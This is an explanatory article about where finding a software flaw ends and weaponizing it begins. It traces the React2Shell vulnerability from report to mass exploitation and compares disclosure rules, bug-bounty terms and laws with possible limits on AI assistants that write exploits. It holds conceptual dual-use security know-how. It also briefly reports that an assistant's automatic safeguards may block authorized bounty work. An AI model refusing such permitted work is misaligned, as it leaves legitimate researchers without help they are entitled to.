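# Where finding a software flaw ends and weaponizing it begins: setting the limit for AI assistants

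## The steps from a software flaw to a working attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security, for instance by reading private data or running commands on someone else's computer. Finding a vulnerability does not by itself give anyone the means to attack. Getting from the first suspicion of a flaw to a break-in takes several steps, and most of them are dual use, meaning they help both attackers and defenders. A maintainer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to use it begin with the same questions about the same code. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take requests in plain language and can write and run code, now do much of this work. The companies that offer them have to decide at what point an assistant should stop helping.

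A flaw in React, a free library that programmers use to build websites, went through every step in about a week. The flaw was in React Server Components, the part of React that runs on a website's server, and it let anyone on the internet run code on that server without logging in. The CVE catalog, a public list of known vulnerabilities, identifies it as CVE-2025-55182, and the press called it React2Shell. It scored 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale.

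### From report to attack

Lachlan Davidson found the flaw and reported it on November 29, 2025, to Meta, the company that created React, through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for such reports. According to the advisory *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (React, 2025), Meta's researchers confirmed the flaw on November 30, and a fix existed on December 1. The React team then spent two days working with hosting companies so they could protect their customers before the flaw became public. On December 3, the team published the fix and the CVE together but withheld how to trigger the flaw. In this process, called coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publication waits for a fix or a deadline.

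A vulnerability with no fix yet is a zero-day. After disclosure or a patch it becomes an n-day, and it stays dangerous on every machine without the fix. CVE-2025-55182 went from zero-day to n-day on December 3. According to Help Net Security's *Max-severity vulnerability in React, Node.js patched, update ASAP (CVE-2025-55182)*, there were then no public reports of attacks and no confirmed public proof of concept (code or steps showing that the flaw was real).

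Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes scanning and attack attempts within hours of the announcement, and SecurityWeek dates the start of exploitation to the same day. Genuine public attack code appeared around 30 hours after disclosure, according to Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). The security firm Rapid7 had checked a working exploit by 4:30 p.m. Eastern time on December 4, according to its *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). The next day, Davidson also published code, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack, and a ready-made module appeared for Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use.

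So the date of the "first attack" depends on whether attempts count. Security Affairs' *AWS*, relaying findings from Amazon's cloud division, reports that on December 4 attackers spent nearly an hour debugging flawed public code against a target. The break-ins with published dates came slightly later. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response center, describes a server on which intruders first installed software on December 5, a little over nine hours after Rapid7's check. CyberScoop's *React2Shell fallout spreads to sensitive targets as public exploits hit all-time high* also dates a ransomware attack that began with the same flaw to December 5. That order would be consistent with attackers needing someone else's working code, but it is weak evidence because anyone who got in on December 3 had good reason to stay hidden.

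### What each step adds

The path starts when a reviewer, a testing tool or an AI assistant flags a suspected bug, code that seems to handle some unexpected input badly. Most bugs have nothing to do with security. At this point an attacker knows where to look but little else, and does not know whether an outsider can reach the faulty code.

A flaw becomes a confirmed vulnerability once someone establishes that an outsider can reach it and that it breaks a protection the software is supposed to keep. The finder and the software maker's security staff normally do this. Davidson, with early input from a colleague, Sylvie Mayer, explored what React2Shell might allow, and Meta's researchers needed a day to confirm the report. An attacker with the same knowledge still lacks a reliable way to trigger the flaw.

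A reproduction, which is an input that makes the program misbehave every time, often by crashing it, supplies that. Maintainers want one so they can check that their fix works. A crash usually stops the program without giving an attacker control over it. With some flaws, however, stopping the program is the whole attack. Reproducing CVE-2025-55184, another flaw in React Server Components made public that December, freezes the server, so anyone who can do it can take a website offline.

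A proof of concept shows what the flaw lets an attacker do, often through a harmless effect such as making the server report its own name. Researchers write one to convince a software maker, and defenders run one to test a patch or a firewall, but it is easy to get wrong. Less than a day after disclosure, Davidson warned about code that worked only if a site's developer had deliberately opened dangerous functions to visitors, which the real flaw does not require. A defender who tested with this code could have concluded that a vulnerable site was safe. An attacker with a genuine proof of concept still needs it to do something useful, and often has to make the code run outside the demonstration it came with.

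A working exploit gains real control or access on a realistic system. Legitimate users include penetration testers and red teams, who attack an organization's systems at its request to find weak points. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) attributes most of the successful exploits the company saw that December to red team assessments. A criminal with a working exploit can break into a machine like the one it was built for, but the exploit may fail on other machines because their settings differ and many sit behind a firewall that detects the attack.

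Weaponization deals with those obstacles, making an exploit reliable, repeatable and ready for use against other people's systems. Trend Micro counted nearly 145 proof-of-concept exploits for React2Shell, of very uneven quality, with features such as getting past firewalls and scanning for victims in bulk. Few people have a legitimate reason to build such things, but some researchers did because Vercel asked them to. Vercel maintains Next.js, a popular framework built on React, and offered $50,000 for each verified technique that got past its own firewall. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* reports that more than 116 researchers took part and Vercel paid $1 million for 20 techniques.

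Attackers with a weaponized exploit still have to find targets. The groups that Cloudflare watched searched internet-wide databases of connected machines for sites built with React. They excluded addresses in China and narrowed their lists by region and type of organization, focusing on Taiwan, Japan, government sites and operators of critical infrastructure. Attackers also need further tools once they are inside. Between December 5 and 7, several intruders installed cryptocurrency miners on the server that JPCERT/CC examined, along with backdoors that let them return later. The break-in was discovered only because a user noticed that someone had replaced the website with a warning to install the patch.

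Performing this last step legitimately requires authorization, which is the system owner's permission to test it. A penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request to the same server. Most vulnerabilities never reach this step. Attackers had exploited only 1% of the CVEs from 2025 by the end of that year, according to VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits.

### Why the steps run together

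The surest way to show that a flaw lets outsiders run code on a server is to run some. React2Shell is an unusually clear example because a single request was enough to exploit it. The instruction in that request determined whether it was a demonstration or an attack. By December 8, Rapid7 was seeing attempts on its honeypots, decoy servers that it keeps online to attract attackers, that used the same technique as the public code of December 4 but tried to install remote-control software.

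Defenders who only wanted to know whether they were at risk ran into the same difficulty. Scanners could detect that a site ran an unpatched version, but some hosting companies had added protections that made such sites safe in practice. Davidson suspected that many of the scanner results people were sending to bug bounties were false alarms, and wrote that no conclusive test could be shared at that time. Davidson did not say why, but such a test would probably have been close to an exploit.

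The amount of work between steps also varies from flaw to flaw. Where operating systems and compilers have protections against a type of bug, getting from a crash to control can take weeks of skilled work. With React2Shell, hardly any work remained once a true proof of concept existed. An AI assistant that stops at "proof of concept" therefore withholds very little help with a flaw like React2Shell, but nearly all of the help needed where those protections exist.

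Security people also disagree on the labels. Rapid7 described the code it checked on December 4 as a "working weaponized proof-of-concept exploit", which combines three steps in one phrase. The CVSS scale previously rated an exploit's maturity as unproven, proof-of-concept, functional or high. Hive Pro (2023) lists the values in its successor as unreported, proof-of-concept and attacked. The new scale has no separate value for a working exploit that nobody has used yet, which is the point where many people would want an assistant to stop.

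A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. React's code is public, so anyone could compare the versions before and after the fix and work out what had been wrong. The React team withheld its explanation, and Davidson withheld the attack code to give people time to patch, but a genuine exploit was circulating about 30 hours later. Socura, a security firm, inferred from the first day's attempts that the groups behind them had either known about the flaw in advance or reverse-engineered the patch very quickly. Neither is certain, because the early attempts may not have been competent. The fix also drew researchers to the surrounding code. In *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components*, dated December 11, React (2025) announced further flaws in the same packages and said that this is common after a critical CVE. One of the repairs then turned out to be incomplete and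 needed its own CVE.

Asking an AI assistant to explain what a patch changed can be a step toward an exploit, even if the user doesn't ask for attack code. An administrator would ask the same question when deciding whether to interrupt a busy website to install the patch that night.

### Three kinds of rule

Suppose someone asks an assistant in mid-December 2025 to write a proof of concept for CVE-2025-55182, to check that the patch on their company's server worked.

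A stage rule sets the limit by the kind of work: finding, proving, exploiting or attacking, regardless of the user's job or who owns the server. If the limit comes before proving, the assistant refuses everyone who sends this request, though it may offer to check the software's version number instead. If the limit comes after proving, the assistant gives everyone the code.

Under an authorization rule, the limit depends on who is asking and whose system is the target. An assistant following this rule gives the proof of concept to an engineer who can show that the company owns the server and has approved the test, but not to an anonymous user who makes the same request.

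An uplift rule sets the limit by attacker uplift, which is what an attacker can do with a model beyond what other available models or tools already allow. By mid-December, VulnCheck had confirmed nearly 200 valid public exploits for this flaw, according to CyberScoop, so one more would have given an attacker almost no uplift and the assistant could have answered anyone. On the morning of December 4, before genuine exploit code was public, the same rule would have led it to refuse even the engineer.

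Each rule depends on something that is hard to know. A stage rule needs a boundary between steps that merge into one another. An authorization rule needs facts that a request does not contain. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone preparing a patch or looking for a way into a system, and the word "my" does not prove that the code is the user's. An uplift rule requires knowing what everyone else currently offers. In the same announcement, OpenAI expected that many models with such cyber skills would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Under an uplift rule, two companies could also each justify a looser limit by pointing to the other.

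The rules can also be combined. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses CVE-2025-55182 as its example. In that example, the user's level of access determines how many of the steps the model will take.

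## What disclosure rules and CVE records ask of the person who finds a flaw

Security researchers had to decide who should see an exploit, and when, long before AI assistants could write one. Many follow some version of coordinated disclosure, which gave React's maintainers four days to prepare before CVE-2025-55182 became public. Researchers who follow it must show that a flaw is real, but they seldom need a working exploit to do so. They share their evidence with different people at different times.

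### From private report to publication

Two international standards describe the work of the vendor, the software's maker. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors receive reports and publish advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how they verify and fix flaws in between. Neither sets a deadline for making a flaw public. Deadlines come from the people who find flaws and from coordinators, organizations that pass reports to vendors and help settle when to publish. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from one of the oldest coordinators, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the phases in order, from reporting and validation to developing the fix, publishing, and getting users to install it.

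The first report is private and should let a stranger reproduce the flaw. OpenAI looks for flaws in other people's software, partly with AI, and its reports typically include reproduction steps or a proof of concept "where possible", according to its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). Under the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, outsiders who find flaws in its systems should be ready to supply reproduction steps and evidence such as proof-of-concept scripts, screenshots or recordings. Finders routinely give the vendor a proof of concept because the vendor needs it to repair the software.

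The vendor's staff then try to confirm the flaw. Sometimes they reject it or decide not to fix it. When that happens, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used products, publishes its technical report (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team sees no reason to keep something secret if the vendor doesn't treat it as a security problem. It says this practice has made vendors assess its reports more carefully.

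Finders disagree about who else should know while the vendor works on a fix. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets the center tell trusted people who can contribute to a solution, including other vendors and operators of critical infrastructure it believes are at risk. Project Zero does not share its reports with affected organizations by default, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. In July 2025 the team began trying a compromise. Within about a week of each report, it would publicly name the vendor, the product and the deadline so that companies building on the software would know to expect a fix, but it would withhold technical details and proof-of-concept code until the deadline (Willis, 2025).

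CERT/CC shares a draft of its advisory with the vendor, the reporter and companies further down the supply chain. All of them then publish, and the CVE record follows. The CVE identifier often exists earlier, because an organization can reserve one while the flaw is still private.

### Why finders set deadlines

CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may move the date if attackers are already using the flaw or if the fix requires changing a technical standard. It considers 45 days hard enough for a large organization to meet and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. It also sees a danger in waiting indefinitely because, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible way to publish often feel they have to go public themselves to force the vendor to act.

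Project Zero's researchers came to favor deadlines after more than a decade of letting vendors choose the date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws the team reported within its deadline, normally 90 days. But that figure may overstate the benefit of deadlines. The team acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so part of the speed may have come from delaying work on other people's reports.

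### What a CVE record requires

To get a flaw into the CVE catalog, a finder applies to a CVE numbering authority, an organization that may assign identifiers. This is often the vendor. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, 2026, the authority is to assign an identifier if it has "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, the flaw falls within its area of responsibility, and the flaw has been made public or is expected to be.

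The CVE rules don't require a working exploit or a proof of concept. They define a vulnerability as a flaw that can be exploited and has some effect on security, but the numbering authority judges whether the evidence shows this. If the vendor agrees that the flaw exists, the authority should normally accept that. If the authority can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign the identifier anyway, and it should not wait for a fix.

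A finished CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the flaw and link to a public source about it. It must also give the flaw's type or cause, though since August a CVE Numbering Authority may leave this open until it knows. The public source must support what the record contains, but it doesn't have to include exploit code.

The CVE rules normally don't count a way around an inherently imperfect defense, such as a tool that detects attacks, as a vulnerability. Many of the firewall bypasses that Vercel paid for in December 2025 would probably not qualify, although they would have made React2Shell attacks more likely to succeed. A finder can get a CVE record for a flaw without weaponizing it, so an AI assistant that refuses to write working exploits does not prevent its users from getting one.

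### Recording how far weaponization has gone

The CVSS scale records this in its exploit maturity metric, which now runs from "unreported" to "attacked". React2Shell's score of 10 does not include the metric, because a basic CVSS score describes the flaw itself. In the current version, filling in the metric can lower a score but not raise it, because the scale treats a missing value as "attacked". A flaw also counts as "attacked" if someone offers a tool that simplifies attacks, such as an exploit kit, even if nobody has reported an attack. A change from "proof-of-concept" to "attacked" can therefore mean that someone has packaged an exploit or that someone has used one.

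CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog if the flaw has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as a patch. A published proof of concept is not enough evidence. React2Shell entered the catalog two days after disclosure. Federal civilian agencies have to deal with each flaw in the catalog by a set date. In July 2026 *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported a three-day deadline for a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server. For flaws outside the catalog, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a daily estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each CVE in the next 30 days.

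Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The requirement does not apply to outsiders who find flaws, and a proof of concept alone does not trigger it.

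### The argument over publishing exploit code

When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day policy in 2000, it refused to distribute exploits because, in its experience, malicious use of them hurt far more people than exploits could help. Around the same time, Levy, whose website SecurityFocus published exploit information, told Government Technology that many vendors dismissed a flaw as "merely a theoretical problem" until somebody wrote an exploit.

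Project Zero also publishes proof-of-concept code, which defenders can use to test fixes, detect attacks and decide which patches to install first. The team believes that attackers usually gain little from the code, because it typically reveals only one of the several flaws they would have to combine, and anyone able to build the rest of the attack could usually have managed without the team's help. Willis (2021) repeated that publication did more good than harm, but the team responded to concerns about opportunistic attacks by giving users 30 days to install a patch before it released the details.

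Project Zero concedes to its critics that attackers may quickly reuse a complete exploit, and that some wait for flaws that need little further work. React2Shell was such a flaw. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much work attackers still have to do after a proof of concept, and AI models reduce that work.

In explaining the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic quotes the US government's position that responsibly disclosing a new flaw is nearly always "clearly in the national interest." The exceptions include flaws that agencies keep for intelligence or law enforcement. The position covers telling people about flaws and doesn't settle whether to publish exploit code. Anthropic cites it in support of letting the model find many kinds of flaws, but still blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

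### More flaws than people can fix

*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year. Anthropic's published counts for open-source software show that its models produced 37,966 candidate flaws in the year to November 2, 2026. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94%. By that date, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. The findings had led to 230 CVE records.

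The small share of patches has several explanations. Fixes take time, and many reports are recent. More than 60% of the reports also went to maintainers without review by an outside firm, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, which suggests most maintainers at least knew about the problem. They also have to deal with unproven AI-written reports from other people. Checking is slow too, and Anthropic says many confirmed flaws have not yet reached maintainers because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

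Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders learn nothing about the flaw from the fingerprint, but they can later use it to check that the published details match the original record.

Anthropic has not always kept its own deadlines. In June 2026, VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the company's 90-day limit unpublished and 168 more that were due to reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were overdue and gave maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. Publishing on time could have exposed users of the unpatched software to attack, but a deadline puts little pressure on vendors if they learn the finder won't enforce it.

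### Shorter deadlines

Despite this backlog, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines within three days of each other in November 2026. Both said roughly that when one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so secrecy protects users for less time. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* contains its new terms. OpenAI does not commit to a fixed date. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that it adopted its policy in June 2025 because it believed AI would make coordinated disclosure a necessary practice.

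| Who reports the flaw | Time from report to publication | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Usually sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | 7 days, under Google's general policy |
| Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest, or after a patch if that comes first | 7 days |
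| OpenAI | No fixed deadline; usually with the vendor's consent | May publish without consent |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to withhold technical details after a patch is released. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an exploit. On that assumption, a waiting period only gives a false sense of secrecy, and Project Zero has dropped it. Anthropic will still generally wait before publishing full details, now 30 days instead of 45, so that users can install the fix. The React2Shell timeline supports Silvanovich's view, at least for open-source software, since withholding the explanation gave users only about 30 extra hours. A delay could still slow down attackers who depend on other people's explanations.

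Project Zero's fixed disclosure date can at first lengthen the wait between a patch and the release of details. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw that a vendor patches on day 47. Under that earlier policy, the details became public on day 77. They now come out on day 90. The date will move to day 60 from February 2027 and to day 30 from January 2028, when a vendor that still needs 47 days will leave its users exposed for more than two weeks before the patch arrives.

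The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried about this kind of exposure. They also warned that some companies might stop trying if they had no hope of meeting the deadline, so Project Zero phased in the change. It rejected longer deadlines for less severe flaws because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Anthropic does allow more time for less severe flaws, which makes sense if the aim is to limit the damage from a discovery and maintainers can't fix everything at once.

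### Who may share what they find

Companies also face growing pressure to share findings more widely before publication. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to let members of Project Glasswing, its restricted-access program for about 50 large organizations, pass on what they found. Quartz (2026) reported that lawmakers and others had argued the restrictions could disadvantage smaller organizations. One of the lawmakers, Representative Josh Gottheimer, wrote to Anthropic that contracts should not stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks.

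A US executive order of June 2, 2026, created a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Secretary of the Treasury. It is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches, and companies take part voluntarily, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a means of coordination, not a way to make companies fix flaws. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, even though a central collection of unfixed flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse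 faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the program could be of some use in deciding what to patch first.

### What an assistant's rule can borrow

In coordinated disclosure, the same proof of concept can be appropriate to share with a vendor on the first day but with the public only months later. An AI assistant following a rule based only on the kind of work can't make that distinction, so it would treat a maintainer who wants to reproduce a reported flaw in their own project like a stranger who wants to attack it.

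The comparison is limited, however, because disclosure rules are written for finders who already have the evidence, and govern whom they show it to. An assistant that writes a proof of concept gives it first to whoever asked, and the company behind the assistant may know nothing about that person. A promise to report the flaw privately doesn't help much if nobody can check it.

The timing is easier to check, because an assistant can look up whether a flaw is in the CVE catalog, whether a patch exists and whether CISA lists it as exploited. A proof of concept that leaks before a patch exists puts everyone who uses the software at risk, but one that leaks months after the patch may add little to what is already public. The hardest period for a rule is the first day or two after a patch, when administrators urgently need a reliable test and attackers don't yet have a reliable exploit, as with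 React2Shell on December 3 and 4.

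## How much proof bug bounties and the law allow

A company that runs a bug bounty decides in advance much of what an AI assistant has to guess. It publishes which systems outsiders may test (the scope), which methods they may use, what evidence a report needs and how much it pays. Someone who tests a system in scope and follows the rules has the owner's permission. The company checks each report and usually pays only the first person to report a given flaw. Microsoft, for example, pays between $300 and $20,000 for flaws in Microsoft 365, and only if the report demonstrates an effect on security. Google paid researchers a total of $17.1 million in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million*.

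Many organizations also have a vulnerability disclosure policy, which gives similar permission without promising money. US federal civilian agencies must publish one. They can only permit tests on systems they control, so CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* instructs them to leave out an outside provider's service unless the provider agrees. In late 2025 Microsoft began paying for flaws in other companies' code and open-source code that affect its online services, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft expands bug bounty scheme to include third-party software*. A researcher who finds such a flaw still has no right to test it on someone else's server without the owner's permission.

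### Prove the flaw, then stop

The usual rule on live systems is to confirm the flaw and go no further. Under CISA's template, researchers may "only use exploits to the extent necessary to confirm a vulnerability's presence." They may not use an exploit to take data, keep command-line access or move on to other systems. They must stop and report what they found once they confirm the flaw or come across sensitive data. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, recommends the same limit to software makers and online services. It also urges them to allow a wide range of methods that mimic real attackers.

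The testing rules for Microsoft's online services prohibit any use of a flaw "beyond initial proof of concept." Researchers may not then list internal files, copy out secrets, run additional code or move to other machines. They may try to break out of a shared container, a compartment that separates one customer's program from another's, but must stop as soon as they succeed. Another passage in the same rules bans any use of a flaw beyond "initial identification and reporting." Read literally, that would rule out even a proof of concept, yet Microsoft asks for proof-of-concept code on its bounty page.

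Programs also differ on what a researcher may look at. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* forbids taking any data but allows viewing it when necessary to prove the flaw. It also forbids moving to other systems but only advises against establishing command-line access. The US Department of Justice, in its framework for disclosure programs, suggests several ways for an organization to protect sensitive information, including letting researchers view it only as far as they need to identify a flaw, without keeping it.

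With a flaw like React2Shell, a researcher could probably stay within these rules by making the server return its own name. Using the same exploit to list the server's files would break Microsoft's rules. An assistant can write a proof of concept that runs a harmless command, but it can't stop the user from replacing that command afterward.

### Programs that pay for working exploits

The limits are much looser for software that researchers can run on their own devices, because they can attack a phone or browser they own without touching anyone else's data. Some programs pay only for a working exploit. Google's v8CTF covers V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and pays $10,000 to the first person who submits an exploit for the version then in use. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which uses V8 flaws to test how well AI models write exploits, points out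 that exploits for already public flaws also qualify. In those cases Google already knows about the flaw and is paying for the exploit.

Google's kernelCTF is a similar program for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Participants in both have to retrieve a secret text from a target machine that Google has set up. At Pwn2Own, a contest that Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative runs, participants attack fully updated products in front of the organizers, who report the flaws to the vendors. The May 2025 contest in Berlin paid out more than $1 million.

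Apple also said, when announcing its current program, that it favors "verifiable exploits over theoretical vulnerabilities." Its operating systems contain markers called Target Flags, which Apple uses to check how much control an exploit gained. In some categories, Apple requires a Target Flag for the full reward. The prices below for Google's phones and browser come from Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*.

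| Program | What the exploit has to achieve | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Google v8CTF | Run code in the V8 version in use | $10,000 |
| Apple, through a web page in Safari | Run code in the process that displays the page | $10,000 |
| Apple, through a web page in Safari | Escape from that restricted process | $300,000 |
| Apple, through a web page in Safari | Gain control in the kernel | $1,000,000 |
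| Google Chrome | Take over the main browser process | Up to $250,000, plus a possible bonus |
| Google Pixel phone | Take over the security chip without any action by the phone's user | Up to $750,000 |
| Google Pixel phone | The same, with lasting access | Up to $1,500,000 |

Google pays twice as much for an attack on a Pixel phone that gives lasting access as for the same attack without it, but a researcher who tried to keep access to a live Microsoft service would break the rules.

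Apple's highest bounty in the table is a hundred times its lowest, although all three attacks begin with a visit to a malicious page. The deeper attacks usually require more flaws, which explains part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that much of the difficulty, and much of what defenders want to learn, comes after the first proof that code runs.

Private buyers pay more. In 2024 Crowdfense, a broker that supplies exploits mainly to governments, publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to take over an iPhone without any action by its owner. A broker's customers lose what they paid for once the vendor patches the flaw, so they have a reason to keep the flaw secret. That leaves people who use the phones exposed to a risk they never agreed to. Building a working exploit is therefore uncontroversial mainly when the target belongs to the researcher or the organizer and the result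 goes to someone who can fix the flaw. A stage rule that bans all working exploits would keep an assistant from helping with work that Google and Apple pay for.

### What the law protects

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, deals mostly with accessing computers without authorization and damaging them. It generally does not prohibit writing an exploit and running it on one's own machine. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the act when the evidence shows good-faith security research. The department defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to make that type of device or service and its users safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owners does not qualify, even if they call it research.

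The 2022 policy can protect a researcher who never had the owner's permission, which a bug bounty cannot do. But it is an instruction to federal prosecutors and did not change the law. State prosecutors don't have to follow it, and a company can still sue.

A safe-harbor clause reduces the risk of a lawsuit. In CISA's sample wording, the organization promises to treat a good-faith effort to follow its policy as authorized research and not to pursue legal action. If someone else takes the researcher to court, the organization will make the authorization known, which may help the defense but can't prevent the case. Because the promise depends on that good-faith effort, a researcher who deliberately copies a customer database to show how serious a flaw is could lose it. Microsoft also has a safe harbor for good-faith testing, but in its testing rules it reserves the right to respond to anything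 that appears malicious, "regardless of intent."

Lithuanian law protects researchers, but on narrow terms. Under the June 2021 rules, listed in HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, researchers must stop searching once they identify a vulnerability. They must report the results to the national cybersecurity center or the organization concerned within 24 hours of starting the search. They may not guess passwords or make unnecessary attempts to validate, copy or change the organization's data. Someone who spent two days building a working exploit before reporting anything would be outside these rules.

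Some laws also cover the tools. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offense to make or supply a hacking tool intending it to be used in a break-in. The same exploit can be legal or criminal depending on who owns the target and what the author plans to do with it. The law is therefore much more like an authorization rule than a stage rule, but the user's purpose also matters.

### What AI-written reports did to bounties

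Curl, a free tool that much other software uses to transfer data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, complained that more and more of them were "AI slop", convincing descriptions of flaws that did not exist. In a talk, he estimated that these made up 30 to 70% of submissions, but said the exact rate was hard to assess. The project began asking people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to the Linux news site LWN. Bans didn't work either, because anyone could open a new account the next day. Curl closed its bounty on February 1, 2026.

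The reports then improved. In March curl went back to HackerOne, a platform that handles reports for many companies, but did not bring back payments. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report involved AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, and Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying the project had never experienced this level of pressure.

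Ending the payments may have discouraged people who sent in whatever a chatbot produced, but better models probably explain much of the improvement. Stenberg heard about the same trend from maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, which has no bounty of its own.

Programs that paid were having more trouble. Submissions to Bugcrowd, another platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false alarms or low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments in April. On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its bounty for open-source software. The company said the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source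 bug bounty*).

Google's experience may be closer to curl's than it appears. Even after the improvement, about five in six reports to curl did not describe a confirmed vulnerability, though many pointed to an ordinary bug. A company that counted only vulnerabilities could have called most of curl's reports invalid.

Useful reports can overwhelm a program too. The Internet Bug Bounty used donations to reward people for finding flaws in open-source projects. HackerOne paused it because discoveries were outpacing the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, depended on that money. Its *Discontinuing security bug bounties* says the project still accepts reports but can no longer pay for them.

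Several companies that kept paying now demand stronger evidence. GitHub's *Raising the bar* calls for a "working proof of concept with demonstrated security impact" and treats a report as incomplete if it only describes what a flaw could lead to. GitHub allows the use of AI as long as the submitter has checked the result. Under the terms in GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026), in force since July 27, a critical flaw earns $10,000 in the public program and at least $30,000 in an invitation-only program for people with a record of good findings. Newcomers can submit up to four reports while they build a record.

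Google now wants "concrete proof of exploitability" on Android or its own devices for flaws in parts of the Linux kernel that it doesn't maintain, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. That is more than a CVE record requires.

Including a working exploit in a report does not guarantee that anyone will look at it. Apple has limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that Bynario, a startup, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks. The limit kept Bynario from reporting an exploit that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. According to 9to5Mac, Apple told the Financial Times that researchers "can easily request an increase". Apple began reviewing Bynario's findings after the newspaper took up the case.

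### When an assistant refuses to write the proof

Some assistants refuse to write the proof that these programs ask for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans finding or exploiting flaws without the system owner's authorization, but allows it within the scope of an authorized bug bounty or disclosure policy. The company's automatic safeguards may still block this work. Anthropic acknowledges that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke the policy, and lets users apply for looser limits.

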